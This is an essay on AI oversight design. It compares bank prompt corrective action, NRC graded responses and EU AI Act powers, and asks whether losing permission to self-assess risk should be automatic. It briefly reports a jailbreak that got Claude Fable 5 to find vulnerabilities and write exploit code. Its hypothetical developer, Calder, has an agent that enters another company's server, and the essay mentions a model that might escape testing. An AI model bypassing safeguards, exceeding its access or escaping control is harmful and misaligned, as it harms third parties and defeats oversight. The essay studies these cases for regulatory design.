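Under PCA, regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors. A bank becomes undercapitalised if, for example, its total capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and it must then submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity, a narrower measure, falls to 2% of its total assets or less, regulators must generally close it within 90 days. The main aim is to protect the federal fund that insures deposits.

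There is good evidence that bank regulators delay when they have a choice. Before the law passed, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how regulators had dealt with troubled banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases, and recommended a system of tripwires.

PCA left regulators free to act before a bank's capital fell, but many waited. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010. Regulators had put 82.5% of them on a watch or review list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. In a separate sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action outside PCA until the 180 days before they failed.

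These figures leave out any bank that recovered while its supervisor waited, so they probably make waiting look worse than it was. Regulators also became faster with practice. Only about 22% of the banks in the sample that failed after June 2009 had faced no action until their last 180 days.

Delay was probably expensive, though it is hard to say how much of the losses it caused. More than 300 failures from 2007 onwards cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO also found that surviving credit unions were more likely than failed ones to have faced PCA before their capital fell to the two lowest categories, but the survivors may have been in better condition to begin with.

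An AI regulator would have less time to act than a bank supervisor. OpenAI took 392 days to get from GPT-5, which it rated below its High threshold for cyber risk, to Astra, which it rated Critical. A regulator who waited 631 days after first doubting a developer's tests might by then be relying on those tests for a far more dangerous model.

### What prompt corrective action achieved

The evidence that fixed rules prevent the harm from delay is much weaker. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest PCA categories. GAO reports what had happened to them by the end of that period:

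| Outcome | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Open, and neither undercapitalised nor on the list | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without going through PCA. After allowing for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that PCA had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

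GAO's main explanation is that capital is a late signal. Bad loans, falling earnings and poor management usually appear first, and by the time they have used up a bank's capital, the bank may be beyond saving. Nearly half of the failed banks that went through PCA had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. In 40% of cases, the bank was already below the first of the three categories when PCA began.

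Other measures would have given earlier warning. GAO built a statistical model from earnings, bad loans, liquidity and similar figures. In early 2008, the model put the average risk of failure over the next year at about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering PCA and about 3% for healthy banks. *Fixing prompt corrective action* likewise proposes replacing the capital ratios with a ratio based on bad assets. It also argues that failed banks lost a larger share of their assets under PCA than before it, but the later period includes the worst financial crisis in decades, so PCA may not be the cause.

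The record is therefore stronger evidence against using capital as the trigger than against making the consequences automatic. A joint review by the bank regulators' inspectors general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), similarly found that regulators had implemented PCA appropriately, but that its reliance on capital limited what it could do. But nobody has shown that automatic rules would work with better measures, because regulators didn't adopt such measures. They raised the capital ratios in 2013 and, as of June 2015, were still considering other triggers, according to GAO.

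Two large bank failures in 2023 showed the weaknesses of both capital-based triggers and supervisory discretion. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital measures in 2022, so prompt corrective action (PCA) gave no warning (GAO 2024). Their supervisors had seen problems as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement actions, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The Federal Reserve began preparing an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but hadn't finished when the bank failed, and Signature's supervisor did not substantially downgrade the bank until the day before it failed (GAO 2024).

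GAO responded by calling for more automatic action. It recommended that Congress consider triggers based on unsafe practices as well as capital, and that the Federal Reserve adopt measurable criteria for escalating its concerns. According to GAO, the Federal Reserve had agreed to adopt such criteria but had not done so by November 2024. regreport.info (2024) reports that officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had supervised Signature, said they would expect examiners to "require, instead of consider" escalation in some situations.

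For frontier AI, the equivalent of lost capital is harm. A trigger set at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage could work as written and still be too late. Other signs can appear much earlier, such as a capability that the developer's assessment missed and that has been reproduced, or a safety assumption that the developer knows has failed.

Some of PCA's benefits would carry over to AI regulation. Regulators told GAO that PCA served as a backstop when other action stalled, and that it helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to spare them. The 90 days' notice also gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids. An AI regulator could use a similar period to find someone to take over a developer's assessments. When GAO surveyed 29 experts, 23 wanted to change PCA, but only two put abolishing it among their top three options.

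### Objections to automatic revocation

Automatic rules produce false alarms, and they apply even when a developer has a good explanation. This matters less if the automatic consequence is short, such as a three-week suspension.

An automatic trigger may also encourage a regulator to wait for it before acting, as some bank supervisors may have done. A law could reduce this risk by stating that triggers set the minimum a regulator must do, and by requiring the regulator to review every developer at fixed intervals even when no trigger has fired.

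Rules also meet circumstances that their drafters didn't foresee. Regulators told GAO that PCA wasn't designed for a collapse as steep as that of 2007 and 2008. An AI rule could fail similarly if several developers used the same contractor, as Anthropic and Google did, and the contractor's mistake caused incidents at all of them. Under automatic revocation, most of the industry would lose permission to assess its own risks in the same week, even though only the contractor might need correcting. The regulator would need the power to override the rule in such a case.

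A developer also has a right to be heard before it loses something valuable. Under American banking law, a bank's capital ratios determine its category, but a regulator who wants to downgrade it for unsafe practices must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. An AI law could make the same distinction. If a developer refused an auditor access, the regulator could stop relying on its self-assessments immediately and hold a hearing soon afterwards, but a hearing would have to come before any finding that the developer had shown poor judgement.

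The hardest objection is that the regulator may have nobody else to assess the developer's risks, because frontier AI has no equivalent of the banks' standard formula. If government testers were worse than the developer's, or had an eight-month queue, revoking the permission might not make the public any safer.

Part of the answer is to treat a rejected claim that a model lacks a capability like a vague one, so that the developer must apply the safeguards it would need if the model had the capability. It could then keep selling the model while someone else tested it. This would work for capabilities that existing safeguards can contain, but if no adequate safeguards exist, or if the model might escape during the developer's own tests, the developer would have to stop until an outside assessor was available. That could cost it a great deal, so a legislature should pay for replacement assessors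 before it makes revocation automatic.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used its discretion very quickly. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

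The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and the government could then lift the order.

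The jailbreak came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

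Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. But if its account is right, the finding was weak evidence that the company assessed risks badly. At launch, Anthropic had said that its safeguards would probably never be perfect, and that it aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or very hard to find. A narrow jailbreak three days later was consistent with that assessment. A jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of attacks with little effort would have damaged Anthropic's credibility much more.

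The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after shutting it down. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests. Government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return for the government dropping the licence requirement, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models.

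The new filter and the tests addressed the flaw, but a promise to help write standards doesn't show whether the flaw still exists. Without published conditions for ending the suspension, nobody outside the negotiations could tell which of the three mattered to the government.

De Mooy, who criticised the lack of published criteria, also objects that Anthropic had no defined path to reinstatement. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, claims that even the administration didn't know what a company had to do to get approval. Secret or missing criteria also invite suspicion about the government's motives. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. There is no public evidence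 that the dispute influenced the June order, but the government couldn't point to a published threshold to show that it hadn't.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed earlier that month, didn't supply one. It told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, and the White House later said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy wants written reasons, a right of appeal and a maximum review period that automatically binds the regulator. Once that period ends, the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

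In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models against a common protocol. TechCentral points out that such a body would not remove the government's power to issue another order like June's. It quotes the R Street Institute, a think tank, calling that power "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any inconvenient company.

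The Fable case complicates the argument that discretion causes delay. Officials there had discretion and acted within three days of the model's release, on evidence that may not have justified acting. Officials can move too quickly as well as too slowly, and a developer can't easily predict which, so published triggers would have helped Anthropic as much as the public.

### Discretion under the EU AI Act

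The European Union has published much more about how its regulator can act, but almost never requires it to. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission, acting through the Office, "may" then use its powers to investigate the matter.

Those powers grow stronger with each article. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. *Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model, either because those documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

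A request for access under Article 92 must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, unlike the June order in the United States. The AI Office may also start a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting access. But the Office could lawfully take no action on an alert from its own scientific panel, so the EU ranks below mandatory review in the table of automatic effects. A small amendment could require the Office to begin an evaluation within, say, 60 days of an alert or publish its reasons for declining.

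The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced an alert from the panel or an evaluation under Article 92.

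It is also unclear how soon the Office could replace a developer's assessment with its own. The European Commission's *Call for participants* sought expert advice on embedded evaluations of models that pose systemic risk, which suggests that the Office is still working out how to conduct them.

### Fixed responses with recorded exceptions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines fixed responses with room for judgement. Under the oversight process it introduced in 2000, inspectors grade problems at a power plant green, white, yellow or red. For many reactor faults, the grade depends on how much the fault raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. White starts at an increase of one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000. The plant also reports indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, which have thresholds for the same colours.

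A table called the action matrix then sets the NRC's response. In simplified form:

| The plant's record | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Everything green | Routine inspections |
| One or two white results | An extra inspection of the causes |
| Three white results in one area of safety, or one yellow | A broader inspection of the causes and how far the problem extends |
| Several yellow results, one red, or a long-lasting weakness in one area | A large team inspection of the plant's performance |
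| Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate, and the NRC can change, suspend or revoke its licence |

An operator can contest a proposed white, yellow or red grade at a conference or in writing before it becomes final. The matrix then determines the response. To do more or less than it prescribes, NRC staff must record their reasons and get approval from the agency's most senior staff official.

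An AI regulator could copy the order of these steps. The developer and the regulator would first argue about what happened and how serious it was, and the consequence would follow once that was settled. This would leave the regulator less room to soften the consequence for a powerful company. The regulator could also copy the graded responses. For example, a first missed capability might lead to an inspection of the developer's test methods, and a second with a separate cause might lead to suspension.

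An AI regulator couldn't use the numbers behind the NRC's colours, because nobody can estimate how much a weak biology test raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe. It would have to grade findings by descriptions, which leave more room for dispute. The NRC also keeps inspectors at the plants it oversees, so it doesn't depend on operators to discover most problems.

Overrides would need tighter limits in AI because there are few frontier developers and almost any exception would benefit a company with political influence. The head of the regulator could approve each override personally, publish the reasons with any secrets removed, and set the override to expire within 60 days. If she overrode the same trigger repeatedly, either the trigger would be badly designed or she would be reluctant to enforce it, and the published reasons would help the legislature tell which.

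### One developer under three systems

Suppose a developer called Calder releases new models in April, August and November. It has a permission to assess its own risks, and three things go wrong during the year:

- On 1 February, a second party reproduces a hacking ability that Calder had claimed its current model lacked.
- On 10 June, Calder's security team learns that one of its agents has entered another company's server. Calder reports this on 30 June, 15 days after a five-day deadline.
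- On 1 October, an auditor concludes that Calder's evidence doesn't support its claim about biological risk. Calder disagrees.

Under free discretion, the regulator asks Calder about the missed capability in February. Calder blames an unusual harness and promises to do better, then assesses its April model with the same methods and releases it. In July the regulator opens an inquiry into the late report, and the inquiry is still open when the August model comes out. Because the audit is disputed, both sides have a reason to wait for a second opinion, and Calder assesses its November model too. The law would equally have allowed a bolder regulator to suspend the permission in February.

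Under automatic suspension with a hearing, reliance on Calder's hacking assessments stops on 1 February, and Calder must apply the safeguards that the hacking ability would require. A panel hears the case within 21 days. If the logs show a single misconfigured test, and Calder has since corrected and rerun it, Calder can assess the April model as usual. If they show that Calder has never tried a strong harness, the suspension continues. The late report in June leads to another suspension and hearing, where the panel may learn from internal messages whether staff were still checking the facts or managers were hiding them. The audit dispute leads only to a second audit.

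Under automatic revocation, Calder loses its whole permission on 1 February, including for biological risks unrelated to the missed capability. It then needs outside assessors or precautionary safeguards for all three new models. Since it has no permission left to lose, only fines would encourage it to report the June incident.

| | Free discretion | Automatic suspension with a hearing | Automatic revocation |
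|---|---|---|---|
| If Calder is a reliable assessor | It probably keeps its permission all year | It loses some or all of its permission for up to six weeks | It loses its permission for at least 11 months |
| If Calder is an unreliable assessor | It may assess all three new models | It loses its permission in February or June, unless it convinces both panels | It loses its permission in February |

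The three systems differ most in February, when the regulator knows least. With the error rates used earlier, one miss in one opportunity leaves a 47% chance that Calder is unreliable, so automatic revocation would be slightly more likely to affect a reliable developer than an unreliable one.

Automatic suspension does better in this example only because the hearings are quick and the panel can read the logs. If the panel accepted every excuse, automatic suspension would be much like free discretion with a three-week pause. If the panel took a year to decide, a reliable developer would suffer almost as much as it would from revocation.

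For a single missed capability, a mandatory review could protect the public almost as well as automatic suspension, and would burden Calder less if it is reliable. The regulator would have until April to finish the review, and Calder couldn't use its own hacking assessment to release the next model before then. Automatic suspension is easier to justify for refusals of access, missing logs and failed safety assumptions that a developer neither reports nor corrects, because these facts need little interpretation and the developer can usually fix the problem. Revocation should always require a decision, since it lasts longest and depends most on judging the developer as a whole.

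### What should restore a permission

A developer should get its permission back only if it provides evidence that addresses the reason for the loss. A promise to improve isn't enough. Neither is a year without an error, because that proves little if the developer's models were harmless.

The regulator can rely again on a developer that refused access once the developer has granted it and the auditor has checked what was withheld. A developer that reported late could show that it has searched its other test records and reported anything it found. A developer that knowingly made a false statement has a harder task, because the regulator can't rely on that developer's account of what it has changed. The developer should pass an independent check of its current assessments and take control of its reports away from the people who approved the statement.

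A developer that has repeatedly missed dangerous capabilities has to show that it can now find the kinds it used to miss. The regulator could have the developer and an outside assessor test the same new models separately and then compare their conclusions, much as the FAA did when its inspectors alternated weeks with Boeing's. But this may take years if few of the models have dangerous capabilities.

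Testing the developer on models with planted abilities would provide evidence sooner. An outside laboratory could train small models to have harmless skills, such as solving an obscure kind of puzzle, that appear only with the right tools or prompts. It would mix these with models that lack the skills, and the developer's testers would have to identify which models had them.

Suppose a developer has missed two capabilities in two opportunities, so the probability that it is unreliable is about 88%. With the same invented error rates as before (5% for a reliable developer and 40% for an unreliable one), finding five out of five planted abilities would lower that probability to about 42%. Finding ten out of ten would lower it to about 7%, but nine out of ten would leave it at about 48%. A short test therefore isn't enough, and even one miss would justify a longer test.

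Planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones, and a developer that wants its permission back will probably assign its best testers. The regulator could allow for this by restoring the permission in stages. The developer might first regain the right to assess minor updates, with an outsider repeating a random sample of its tests. It would regain the right to assess new frontier models only after the outsider's results matched its own.
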